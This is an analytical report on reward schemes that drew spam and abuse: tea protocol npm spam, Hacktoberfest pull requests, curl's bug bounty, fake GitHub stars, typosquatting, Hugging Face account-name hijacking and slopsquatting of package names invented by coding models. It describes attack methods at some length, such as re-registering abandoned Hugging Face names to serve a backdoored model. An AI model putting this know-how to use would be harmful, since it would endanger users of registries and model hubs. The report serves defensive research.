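The researchers then applied the filter again to other tea-related packages by the same authors, which added 7,744 to the total.

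An honest package could easily meet all three conditions. Suppose a student published a useful tool for converting dates in May 2024, registered it with tea and got 40 downloads a week. The filter would class it as spam, because none of the conditions depends on what a package does. The researchers defined spam as packages without novel functionality, but they did not test for that directly.

The download limit particularly disadvantages newcomers. It comes from a 2014 estimate by npm's maintainers of how many weekly downloads bots and mirror sites could produce by themselves. A package below the limit may have no human users, but it may also just be new or obscure, as most npm packages are. The roughly 16,300 most popular packages receive more than 99% of all downloads.

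The filter can also miss spam. *The Implications of Crypto Rewards on RubyGems.org* (Mensfeld, 2024) describes a Ruby package with more than 100,000 downloads whose source code gained a tea.yaml file after six years. Accounts linked to it had been publishing empty packages that referred to a fairly popular one. On npm, the filter would treat a package that old as legitimate because of its date.

Still, most of the flagged packages probably were spam. When Wyss and colleagues removed them, the early 2024 spike in the chart of new tea-related packages almost disappeared, leaving a fairly steady flow. If the filter had caught a great many legitimate packages, there should have been a dip instead. A few thousand mistakes would be hard to see on such a chart, though.

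The arrangement of files in each package gives a rough upper limit on how many flagged packages were legitimate. In a random sample of 500,000 npm packages, 49% had an arrangement that no other package in the sample shared, compared with 2.68% of the flagged packages, or about 5,550. If legitimate flagged packages were unique as often as packages in the random sample, there were at most about 11,000 of them. Even if all 11,000 were registered packages, over three quarters of registered packages would still be spam. The 98.6% figure is best read as an upper estimate, but a more cautious estimate would hardly change the conclusion about tea.

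Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 fake packages using a stricter filter, which relied on signs such as a package and nearly all its dependencies appearing within four weeks of each other. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes, which implies with 95% confidence that at most 3% were wrongly flagged.

These totals are far below Phylum's 613,000 or more. Phylum's reviewers accepted various signs of tea spam, such as gibberish names and implausible lists of dependencies, while the two academic teams looked for packages linked to a registered one. That may explain part of the gap, but the threefold difference between Phylum's total and that of Wyss and colleagues is large, and the exact number of spam packages remains uncertain.

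The spam also distorted a popularity metric that people outside tea relied on. When Swierzy and colleagues listed the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fakes. Security researchers had used such lists as samples of trustworthy packages, for instance to test malware detectors. No fakes remained in the top 1,000 when the team also counted indirect dependents.

### Spam without malware

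Wyss and colleagues saw no directly vulnerable or malicious code in the spam, though malware was not one of their research questions. Phylum and Socket, which analyse every new npm package for threats, had not found any malware either, and Sonatype and the RubyGems team described the packages they examined as harmless in themselves. The reward brought in hundreds of thousands of useless packages but no known backdoors.

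The spammers earned points from the number of dependents, whether or not anyone installed the packages. Malicious code would therefore have added nothing to the score, and it would have given the registry a stronger reason to delete the package.

Phylum warned that such a flood of packages makes real malware easier to hide, and that one malicious package inside a dense web of dependencies could reach any outside project that accidentally linked to it. It also predicted that AI models trained on these packages would almost certainly produce worse output. These risks are plausible, but Phylum gave no example of any of them happening.

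### Amazon's 150,000 packages

In late October 2025, researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, began using a new rule to detect suspicious npm packages. By 12 November they had found more than 150,000 linked to tea, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. Others had already counted parts of the same campaign. Endor Labs, a security company, had found over 43,000 packages published by at least 11 accounts over almost two years, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of fake packages flood npm registry in major attack*. These counts overlap, so adding them together would include many packages twice.

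AWS described the packages as "self-replicating", and SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* called them a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. Writing for Socket, Burckhardt (2025) disputed this in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*. The packages contained a script that published endless new packages under random names, but it ran only if someone started it by hand, not when a package was installed. Burckhardt traced the packages to about a dozen accounts created for the campaign and found no sign that the script had spread to anyone else's machine.

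Burckhardt's account is more convincing. A worm would have left packages under the names of unsuspecting developers, and AWS reported no such victims. AWS described in detail a coordinated group using automated tools, which also fits his account. It also acknowledged that the packages did not contain "overtly malicious code", although its headline used the word "malicious".

AWS submitted the packages to a public list of malicious packages run by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, which gave each one an identifier within 30 minutes on average. One entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-168805* (2025), has the summary "Malicious code in tealoveness74 (npm)" but describes a script for inflating tea scores. A researcher who counted entries would mistake the spam for a huge surge of malware in November 2025. The listing was still useful because it allowed companies to block the packages automatically.

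### Who paid for the clean-up

The registries had to deal with the spam although they had no part in the scheme. At RubyGems, staff first had to work out whether the empty packages were an attack or a cover for one. Mensfeld reports that they then tightened the limits on publishing and took action against accounts created only for spamming. The clean-up briefly delayed updates to the index that programmers' tools use to find packages. Many of the empty packages came from accounts that also had legitimate packages, so a rule that exempted established accounts would have missed them.

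npm was slower to clear the spam. In August 2024 Phylum found that npm was removing packages more slowly than spammers were adding them. In March 2025, 93.8% of the packages that Wyss and colleagues had flagged were still on the registry. They took up storage and gave more work to every service that scans or indexes npm. npm did take down the packages from the November campaign, according to Burckhardt.

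tea did respond to complaints. It announced safeguards the day after a maintainer wrote publicly about the unwanted pull requests, and it later required owners to add the tea.yaml file to their project directly. That made it harder to claim someone else's project, but did nothing about packages that spammers had created themselves. After the November 2025 reports, tea halted rewards for the affected period and promised new anti-spam rules. Howell said it would cut the farmers' rewards.

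In September 2025, tea held a public sale at $0.0005 per token. Trading officially began on 4 June 2026, and the price fell 75% in the first hour. *What happened to tea* reports from trading records that a week later the price was 86% below the sale price. By about August, CoinMarketCap's *Tea Protocol price* showed it at roughly $0.000045, 91% below the sale price. Weak markets and a badly handled launch contributed to the fall, so spam alone does not explain it.

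Many trial participants may never receive anything. A week after the launch, some who had completed identity checks said tea had told them they were not eligible for the free tokens they had spent two years earning points towards. The company officially said that nobody had ruled out a distribution. The people who flooded npm in 2024 were therefore working for a payment that was uncertain from the start.

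### What carries over to models

Models, like npm packages, cost little to publish, and a script can upload many of them. A scheme that paid according to a model's number of derivatives would have the same weakness as teaRank. Anyone can upload a lightly altered copy and name the original as its parent, just as tea's spammers declared dependencies on their own packages. A small model or adapter would be enough, so the expense of training a large model would do little to deter spammers.

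tea also shows that people may respond to a reward before it exists. If a university announced that it would one day recognise open-source contributions, some students might start uploading before anyone had decided what would count. And as with tea, the cost would fall on someone else: the university would give out the credit, while Hugging Face would have to store and scan the uploads.

Unlike tea, most of the official schemes do not let participants stay anonymous. A tea participant could open dozens of accounts, collect points through each, and had little to lose except the points. A student has one enrolment, can use a course credit only once, and may face discipline for cheating. Publishing 10,000 models would gain her little if the course requires one good one. If her mark depended on downloads or likes, however, she would have a reason to use Sybil accounts to raise the figures for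 the one model under her name.

Human assessment is the other big difference. In a filing published by Blockworks, tea presents itself as an answer to "subjective grant processes", among other problems. Swierzy and colleagues compared tea with one such process, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which had 17 million euros to spend on open-source software in 2024. Applicants describe the work they plan, and the fund's own technologists and outside experts assess it in stages that can take six months. The fund pays as projects reach agreed milestones, so someone who only pretends to run a project would struggle to get paid.

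The researchers concluded that fraud against the fund was unlikely to succeed. They based this judgement on how the process works. They did not test it with fake applications, and the fund publishes few details of its reviews. They saw no way to prevent fraud against tea as long as any of the popularity metrics they examined directly decided who got the money.

Some official schemes fall between the two. Shanghai's download threshold for open models, for instance, applied only to registered organisations, but a simple script can inflate downloads. Swierzy and colleagues advise assessors to look for figures that don't fit together, such as many dependents but few downloads. They also recommend examining how a project has developed over several years, because a long history is hardest to fake. A student's first model has no history, so her assessor would have to examine the model itself.

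## Low-quality submissions and purchased popularity

Participants in the tea protocol hoped to sell the tokens they earned. People have also flooded open-source projects for rewards as small as a T-shirt, usually with pull requests or reports that volunteers had to read. In several cases the organisers or maintainers changed the rules and published figures afterwards.

### Hacktoberfest's T-shirts

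Every October the cloud company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, an event meant to get more people to contribute to open source. In 2020 participants who made enough pull requests could choose a T-shirt or have a tree planted. The requests could go to any project on GitHub, and projects had no way to decline, according to InfoQ's *Hacked off Hacktoberfest* (2020).

That year a YouTube video taught thousands of people how to make a trivial pull request, according to the case study *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*. Some participants set up fake repositories and approved their friends' requests, which took up nobody else's time. Others sent requests to real projects. Gooding (2024), in *Express.js Spam PRs Incident Highlights the Commoditization of Open Source Contributions*, quotes Domenic Denicola, a maintainer who, with his colleagues, had closed 11 spam requests on one repository before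 October began in his time zone. Each request notified 485 people, and a maintainer then had to open, judge, close and label it, lock the discussion and report the sender.

DigitalOcean changed the rule on 3 October so that a request counted only if the project had opted in by adding a "hacktoberfest" tag to its repository, or if a maintainer had labelled the request as accepted. DigitalOcean's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020) promised to honour valid requests made before the change.

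Roughly the first three days produced 114,944 of these requests. At that pace, more than a million would have qualified by the end of the month. In its later recap, DigitalOcean counted 621,104 requests to participating projects. Maintainers merged, approved or labelled as accepted at most 269,000 of them. The opening days of such events are probably always the busiest, so the rule can't account for the whole difference, but it very likely reduced the number of T-shirts that people earned with junk requests.

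It is less clear whether the rule reduced the number of junk submissions. Maintainers labelled 9,598 pull requests as spam or invalid in 2020, compared with the 3,712 spam labels that Domenic Denicola reported for the year before, but they may have labelled more because they were angrier. The 2020 figure also covers only participating projects, while the rule was mainly meant to protect projects that were not participating. In early 2024, Gooding still described Hacktoberfest spam as something maintainers put up with every year.

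### A tutorial that used a real project

Nobody pays beginners to contribute to Express.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, but a contribution looks good on a CV. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency". GitHub shows contributors' pictures on a project's page and marks their daily activity on their profiles, and recruiters look at both. This recognition is probably the closest existing equivalent to having a university or employer count open-source work.

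Apna College, a YouTube channel with 4.86 million subscribers, published a beginners' lesson that demonstrated a pull request on the real Express.js repository. The video had 1.4 million views by February 2024, and students had sent the project hundreds of meaningless pull requests. Gooding reports that some onlookers then harassed the students and emailed the maintainers, which made more work for everyone.

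Even if there had been 1,000 requests, fewer than one viewing in a thousand would have led to a request. A scheme that reaches millions of people can overwhelm a project with requests even if almost all of those people behave sensibly.

The channel pinned a comment under the video asking students to practise in their own repositories. About a year later, the pull requests were still coming. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / expressjs/express issues and pull requests* lists the project's latest 100 items at that time, covering about two months. Of the 84 that were pull requests, 48 were titled "Update Readme.md" or a slight variation, such as the same words followed by "Hehehe". GitHub suggests a title like this when someone edits the file in a browser and doesn't describe the change.

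All 48 requests were closed. The list does not separate merged requests from rejected ones, so a few may have been useful, and it does not show how many senders had watched the video. But the pinned comment was only advice, and a student who ignored it could send a request as easily as before.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it, through HackerOne, a site that handles such reports. A false report earned nothing, so on paper the scheme rewarded only good work.

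The trouble was the price of trying. Sending a report makes financial sense when the chance that it succeeds, multiplied by the reward, is greater than the cost of writing it. Suppose a bounty is $500 and a careless report has a 1% chance of earning it. The report is then worth $5 to the sender, which doesn't justify an afternoon's work but easily justifies a minute with a chatbot. If a maintainer needs half an hour to check each report, a hundred of them take 50 hours and contain one real flaw. (These numbers are invented.)

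Stenberg (2025), who leads curl, wrote in his weekly email of 20 December that the team had received twelve reports through HackerOne in the past week and confirmed none. Several were "slop", or careless AI-written text. Good reports were also arriving, some by email. In January he announced that payments would stop at the end of the month. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

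On 12 February Stenberg (2026) told his mailing list that the number of reports had fallen but some slop was still arriving, and two weeks later he wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially". He did not credit the closure alone, because curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether the senders just hadn't found the new address yet. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without payments.

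By late April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. They were also much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that around 15 or 16% turned out to be real vulnerabilities, as high a share as in 2024, before the slop began. Nearly all the reporters were now using AI.

The slop probably stayed away because AI tools improved, though closing the bounty may have helped in February by driving away careless reporters. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People on more than twenty other projects told him that they were seeing the same thing, which curl's decision can't explain.

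The volume of reports is harder to explain if money was the problem. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. None of those reporters could expect a payment from curl. Many presumably wanted to get public credit for a find or try out a new tool, and AI had made both very easy.

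The exhausted maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalls ignoring one report sent to his private address that month. No company bought a support contract to get around the pause. The maintainers came back rested, but the pause had kept out good reports as well as bad ones, and reports had hardly slowed at other projects where Stenberg was on the security team.

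From 26 October, curl asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg admitted that this does not reduce the work per report, but he hoped to spread the work over more people. He accepted that attackers would learn of some flaws a little earlier.

An episode in November shows how even accurate reports can overwhelm a project. Curl had joined a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. A researcher using the same service also found one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and a blunt limit on reports could have blocked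 that one.

### Buying stars on GitHub

People can also buy the appearance of popularity instead of making anything. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and many developers consider star counts when choosing software. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Other people trade them, and at least one company has offered gifts in exchange for them. GitHub forbids all of these practices.

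*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) looks for fake stars among 326 million that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. Its detector, StarScout, searches for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, does almost nothing else and goes silent. The other is a large group of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same times, as they would if one merchant controlled them all and had deadlines to meet.

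Both patterns can occur innocently. Someone might join GitHub to star a friend's project and never return. Fake accounts also star famous projects that never paid them, probably to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects with a sudden spike of suspicious stars that made up a substantial part of their total. This reduced the count from about 6 million suspected fake stars, the figure in the paper's title, to 3.81 million, given by 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories.

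They could not check directly whether a star was fake, so they used two indirect tests. Security researchers had already exposed a group of malware repositories that used fake stars, and StarScout found 81% of those repositories and 76% of the accounts behind them. The team also checked how many of the repositories and accounts it had flagged no longer existed on GitHub:

| | Deleted by January 2025 |
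|---|---|
| Flagged repositories, after the filter | 90.4% |
| Random repositories with at least 50 stars | 5.0% |
| Flagged accounts, after the filter | 57.1% |
| Random accounts that had starred such repositories | 3.5% |

These gaps are far too large to be chance. But GitHub may have removed a repository for malware or copyright reasons without considering its stars, and the known group in the other test also consisted of malware. Both tests show that StarScout is good at finding malicious projects with fake stars. They are much weaker evidence that it can spot an ordinary start-up that bought a few hundred stars to impress investors.

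Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the stars given in a month, but the number of projects with suspicious spikes surged in 2024. At the peak in July, these projects made up 16.7% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

It is uncertain how many of these repositories spread malware, because most were deleted before anyone could examine them. The deleted ones often had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and from these names the researchers infer that most were phishing repositories, set up to trick people into downloading malware. This is plausible, since similar repositories that were still online did contain malware. The evidence is firmer for the repositories that remained online. In a random sample of 299, the researchers judged 93, or 31%, to be spam or phishing. They reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all had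 disappeared by August 2025.

Many of the other surviving projects were about AI, including the code for academic papers and products from start-ups working on language models. AI projects also made up 25 of the 78 flagged repositories that reached GitHub's trending page, more than any other category.

Few flagged projects got into other people's software. Only 229 had links to packages on a registry, and about 70% of those packages had no dependents there. Socket, which employs one of the researchers, added a warning about fake stars to its security product, and the warning appeared for 283 of two million customer software inventories. So for most of these projects, any false trust the stars might have created did not lead other developers to adopt them, though people looking for a free copy of Photoshop could still have infected their own computers.

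The team also tested whether buying fake stars attracts real ones. They tracked projects monthly and estimated how a project's new real stars varied with the real and fake stars it had gained earlier, after allowing for lasting differences between projects. A 10% rise in real stars went with about 3.6% more real stars the next month. A 10% rise in fake stars went with about 0.7% more real stars the next month and 0.3% more the month after. From the third month on, projects that had gained more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones.

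This is a correlation, and He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced, short-sighted maintainer might be more likely both to buy stars and to run a project that people lose interest in. A brief boost may also be all the buyer needs. Someone who expects their phishing repository to be deleted within days doesn't need a loyal audience, and neither does an applicant who has to pass a threshold on a particular date.

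StarScout cannot prove that any particular project bought stars, or show who paid for them. If it were wrong about 1% of the repositories, it would still wrongly flag about 180 projects. The researchers say that nobody should punish a project on this evidence alone. GitHub has better evidence, such as the internet addresses that accounts use, but does not share it. An award committee that counted stars could likewise notice a suspicious pattern but not prove fraud.

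### A conference with twice as many papers

Publishing already earns academics jobs and promotions, and AI has recently made papers much easier to write. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665.

STOC tightened its rules for 2027 as an experiment. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. The conference publishes submissions with their authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

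Submissions still doubled, though no one can say how many there would have been under the old rules. The count alone doesn't show that the papers are worse. AI also lets good researchers finish more good work, and at curl the number of reports doubled while their quality rose. Reviewers have more work either way, because they have to read a paper to judge its quality.

The cap probably does little to reduce total submissions, since it affects only people who would have sent six or more papers. If a thousand researchers each submit two papers instead of one, none of them comes near the limit. The machine-learning conference ICLR set a looser cap of 20 papers per author for 2027, but allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The one-paper limit does restrict people who submit work they don't understand, but it also restricts talented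 students with two good papers.

STOC's video targets the problem the committee described. Writing a paper no longer proves that its authors understand it, but explaining it on camera still takes some understanding, or at least some rehearsal. The video takes an honest author perhaps an hour, while someone who had an AI write five papers overnight has to learn something about all five and risks embarrassment under their own name.

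### Which rules make junk more expensive

GitHub has the same problem on a much larger scale. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. These requests were accepted, so most of the growth may well be useful work. But reviewing each one still takes a person about as long as before.

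In 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to close a request, or wait for a maintainer to merge one, before opening another. This gives outsiders a reason to avoid careless requests, because each one takes up a place they could have used for a better one. A maintainer of the AI project AutoGPT told GitHub that the limit had made the team want to review requests again. This is weak evidence, because GitHub published the praise on its own blog and gives no before-and-after counts. The scientific software project SciPy is trying the limit after a surge of automated requests, and Evgeni, in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, apologised in advance to any human contributors it might affect.

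The limit applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop someone from sending one bad request to each of 300 projects. GitHub acknowledges this and is looking for a remedy. People can also get around the limit with Sybil accounts, since a new GitHub account is free. STOC's cap is harder to evade because a researcher's name and reputation are hard to replace.

GitHub also plans to let contributors pass the limit automatically if they have an older account or an earlier accepted request in the same project. Account age is a poor test. Hao He and colleagues found that many of the accounts in coordinated star campaigns had been active for about as long as ordinary ones. An accepted request is better evidence because a maintainer had to read it.

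Another planned GitHub feature will let maintainers archive a bad pull request to remove it from the main list. A maintainer still has to look at the request first, and the sender loses nothing. Curl's July pause did not penalize bad reports either, since anyone could wait and send one in August.

Hiding works better when the sender needs other people to see the result. Under a proposal by He and colleagues, GitHub would quietly stop counting stars from suspicious accounts, so someone who paid for 500 of them would see no increase in the project's star count. Hacktoberfest's opt-in rule similarly withheld credit. People could still send junk to any project, but a pull request no longer counted toward a T-shirt unless the project had opted in or a maintainer accepted the request.

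A university that wants to reward open-source work could copy that rule for code by counting only contributions to projects that have agreed to take part. The rule would not work for a new model on a hub, where no maintainer has to accept the upload. The closest substitute is probably STOC's video. An examiner could ask the student to explain where her training data came from and how she tested the model, which would take a few minutes if she did the work but be awkward if she only renamed someone else's files. This would catch lazy students much more often than malicious ones, because a student who deliberately poisoned a model would know how it was made and could leave out the poisoning.

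## Look-alike and abandoned names in registries and model hubs

Someone publishing a new project can gain trust quickly by buying stars to make it look popular, or by using a name that people confuse with one they already trust. Programmers' tools fetch packages and models by name, so someone who gets the name slightly wrong downloads whatever is published under that other name, and may never notice.

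### Misspelled and misremembered names

Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, collected 1,232 attacks of this kind that security companies, registries and others had documented since 2016. They sorted them into thirteen categories. Some attackers changed or swapped letters, as in "experss" for "express". Others relied on users misremembering a name, so they reversed its words (nmap-python for python-nmap), used British spelling (colourama for colorama), or added a plausible ending.

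A single campaign on RubyGems produced 722 of the attacks by changing the hyphens and underscores in existing names. The security company ReversingLabs exposed a RubyGems attack of this type, in which a package called atlas-client imitated the established atlas_client and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker's wallet. PyPI prevents this by rejecting any name that only replaces an existing name's underscores with dashes. The Rust registry, crates.io, uses a tool that checks for a wider range of similar names, according to *Typosquatting in Package Managers* (2025).

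Neupane and colleagues argue that most attackers don't rely on typing errors, since 82% of the attacks fit a more specific category than a one-letter typo. Without the RubyGems campaign, the figure drops to 43%, so the claim depends heavily on one batch of names.

### Imitated organisations

A model's full name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name, as in meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf. Anyone can reuse the model name under their own account, so a user who wants the original has to check the account name.

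Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists accounts that imitated Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other companies. Protect AI, which sells a model scanner, found them while checking more than 500,000 models. One was called facebook-llama, which sounds like an official account of Meta, the owner of Facebook and maker of the Llama models. A repository there contained code that contacted an outside website if a user loaded the model and allowed it to run its own code. Protect AI found malicious code under several of the imitated names but did not publish a count.

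Organisation verification is the most direct remedy. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) describes how an organisation can verify its identity on Hugging Face by proving that it controls a web domain. An impostor could not have done this with Meta's domain. But Protect AI points out that people easily overlook a missing verification badge, and that a program downloading a model had no way to tell whether the account was verified. Applications normally load models this way, so the badge was unavailable where it would be most useful. File signing could help, because software can check a signature automatically.

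A company could also let its staff use only releases from verified accounts. This would stop many imitations but exclude the hobbyists and students whom reward schemes are meant to attract, since few of them have an organisation to verify. Verified publishers can still be careless, because verification only confirms who runs an account.

### Abandoned names

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could register the name and upload a different model under the old model's name, and that software still referencing the original would download the new one.

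Deleting an account normally breaks that software, so its developers have a chance to notice. The danger is harder to see if the owner first moved the model to another account, perhaps because another company bought the business. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working. If the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirect stops and the software receives the stranger's model, without anyone seeing an error at any stage.

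Unit 42 tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that gave them remote access to any machine that ran it. They got into both services' computing environments, though their access on Google's was limited to an isolated container. They removed the harmful code afterwards.

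Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have left the hub and blocks customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describes no similar change at either, and it considers the risk unresolved.

Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. These projects were exposed but not necessarily compromised, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many projects it searched. Developers can protect themselves by specifying an exact version of a model, which an impostor's repository won't contain, or by keeping their own checked copy. But Hugging Face could protect far more people by never reissuing the name of an account that had published a widely used model.

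Rewards could lead to more abandoned names. For example, a student might upload a model for course credit and delete the account after graduating. This would matter only if someone's software relied on the model, which is unlikely for most coursework.

### Names that language models invent

AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of these invented names, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's package. Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

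Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages in their answers against PyPI and npm. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model answered. Two years earlier, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap has closed, at least among leading models.

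Churilov tested the models in April 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. He also did not let them look anything up, whereas a coding agent can search a registry before recommending a package. His figures may therefore overstate the problem for people who use the latest tools, but many people still rely on older or smaller models.

The invented names were often the same. All five models made up 104 names in common, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. (Four of these names were in a part of npm reserved for one organisation, where outsiders can't register anything.)

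Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November, which allowed a test of whether attackers use such lists. Over roughly that period, people registered one of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 invented names that were not on the list, or about 1% of each group. One of the 24 carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to defenders who wanted to keep attackers out.

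This is only mildly reassuring, because few people seem to have seen the list and the study was so small that it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%. Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models still suggested even though malware had once been published under them.

Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a bad name only while that name is unregistered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspect names they flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality look-alikes of well-known projects. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names while the model is still writing. Such a tool would also miss these look-alikes if it accepted every registered name.

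### How many look-alikes are harmful

Neupane and colleagues also searched npm for look-alikes. They compared the 24,871 packages that had at least 15,000 downloads a week with about 1.73 million less popular ones, using rules based on eleven of their categories. Researchers from two Chinese universities presented a similar search of Hugging Face at the Internetware conference in June 2025. They compared models and datasets with the 100 most popular of each, and looked for imitated organisation names.

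| | Names searched | Look-alikes | Share of look-alikes with signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages | about 1.73 million | 210,741 | 0.08% known to be malicious |
| Hugging Face models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% suspicious and harmful |
| Hugging Face datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% apparently deliberate imitations, judging from a sample |
| Hugging Face organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% explicitly malicious |

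About 12% of the less popular npm packages resembled a popular one, compared with 0.15% of Hugging Face models. This gap doesn't show that look-alikes are rarer on Hugging Face, because the npm study checked against nearly 250 times as many popular names. A Hugging Face search limited to the top 100 misses imitations of any name outside that group.

The last column is also hard to compare because each row uses a different standard. For npm, a package counted only if someone had already identified it as malware. The dataset figure measures intent, and someone can deliberately imitate a popular dataset without poisoning it. The model figure is the most useful for the hub. It implies about 164 suspicious models, or one in 6,200 of those searched. The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face.

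Neupane and colleagues tested whether a confusing name is a warning sign by comparing the npm look-alikes with 150,000 packages that their rules had not flagged. Known malicious packages were about three times as common among the look-alikes (168 packages, or 0.080%) as in the other group (40 packages, or 0.027%).

But 111 of the 168 were documented attacks that the team had used to write its rules. The other 57 are 0.027% of the look-alikes, the same rate as in the comparison group. Excluding the 111 overcorrects, since they were real attacks with confusing names. Still, the threefold difference is not independent evidence that an unfamiliar look-alike is more dangerous than any other obscure package.

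Many of the flagged names would not fool people. The team asked 64 people with programming experience to rate 784 of the pairs, with three ratings for each. At least two raters found the names potentially confusing in 45% of pairs, and all three found them highly confusing in 6%.

Even a truly confusing name can be registered without malice. Developers publish modified copies of existing packages, or pick a similar name by chance. Someone once registered "loadsh", a misspelling of the popular package lodash, to stop an attacker from taking it. When Neupane and colleagues sent their results to npm, staff acknowledged them and explained that npm's terms do not forbid confusing names, but had made no final decision by the time the paper appeared.

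### Telling imitations from innocent copies

Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, tried to separate malicious look-alikes from harmless ones by checking each package's description, maintainers and history, among other things, as well as its name. They first examined 601 look-alikes from the npm study that nobody had identified as malware. They judged 464 (77%) to be harmless and believed the other 137 had been set up for future attacks but contained no malicious code yet.

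Some attackers wait before adding malware. In 32 of 240 confirmed npm attacks, they added it at least five days after the package first appeared. But a judgement about somebody's plans is hard to check, and a beginner's unfinished project may also lack a description and a helpful name.

A security company uses the resulting detector, which covers six sites, including Hugging Face. The company's analysts had reviewed 1,561 alerts and confirmed 301 as threats, with another 37,266 alerts still to review. Only 63 of the threats contained malware, while 230 were suspected of being set up for later attacks. The final version of *ConfuGuard* reports 630 confirmed attacks and a false-positive rate of 28%, compared with 13% in the earlier version.

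False alarms can also harm legitimate publishers. The detector flagged a package belonging to one of the security company's own customers, partly because the package had no documentation. The customer complained that the warning had damaged its reputation, and the company now keeps a list of customers' packages that the detector should not flag.

Look-alike names are harder to detect among models, because a legitimate derivative normally carries the original's name. Someone who converts Llama-2-7b-chat to the GGUF format will probably call the result Llama-2-7b-chat-GGUF. On npm, typosquatting detectors check for endings added to popular names. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that small changes like this are part of the naming convention for models, and concluded that ordinary typosquatting detectors would miss some attacks that exploit the convention.

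Jiang and colleagues' detector flagged a case in which an account called TheBlock offered a model with the same name as one from TheBloke, whose version had 92,000 downloads a month. The matching model name is weak evidence of deception, since honest uploaders also reuse model names. The similar account name is much more suspicious, which is another reason to concentrate on verifying accounts.

### Would more rewarded releases hide more imitations?

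More releases would probably mean more innocent look-alikes, and so more false alarms. Of the 1,561 alerts that analysts reviewed, 1,260 were not confirmed as threats. If a reward doubled the 1,260 unconfirmed alerts while attackers did nothing new, analysts would have to review 2,821 alerts to find the same 301 threats, and the share of alerts worth acting on would fall from 19% to 11%. Tens of thousands of alerts are already waiting, so some real attacks would presumably stay online longer.

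A name's resemblance to another is also less informative as a registry grows. npm had 1.8 million names in April 2022 and about 4.2 million in July 2026. When Churilov checked the 104 names that all five models had invented, 81 were within two small edits of a registered package. He gave this little weight, because so many names are in use that almost any name resembles one of them.

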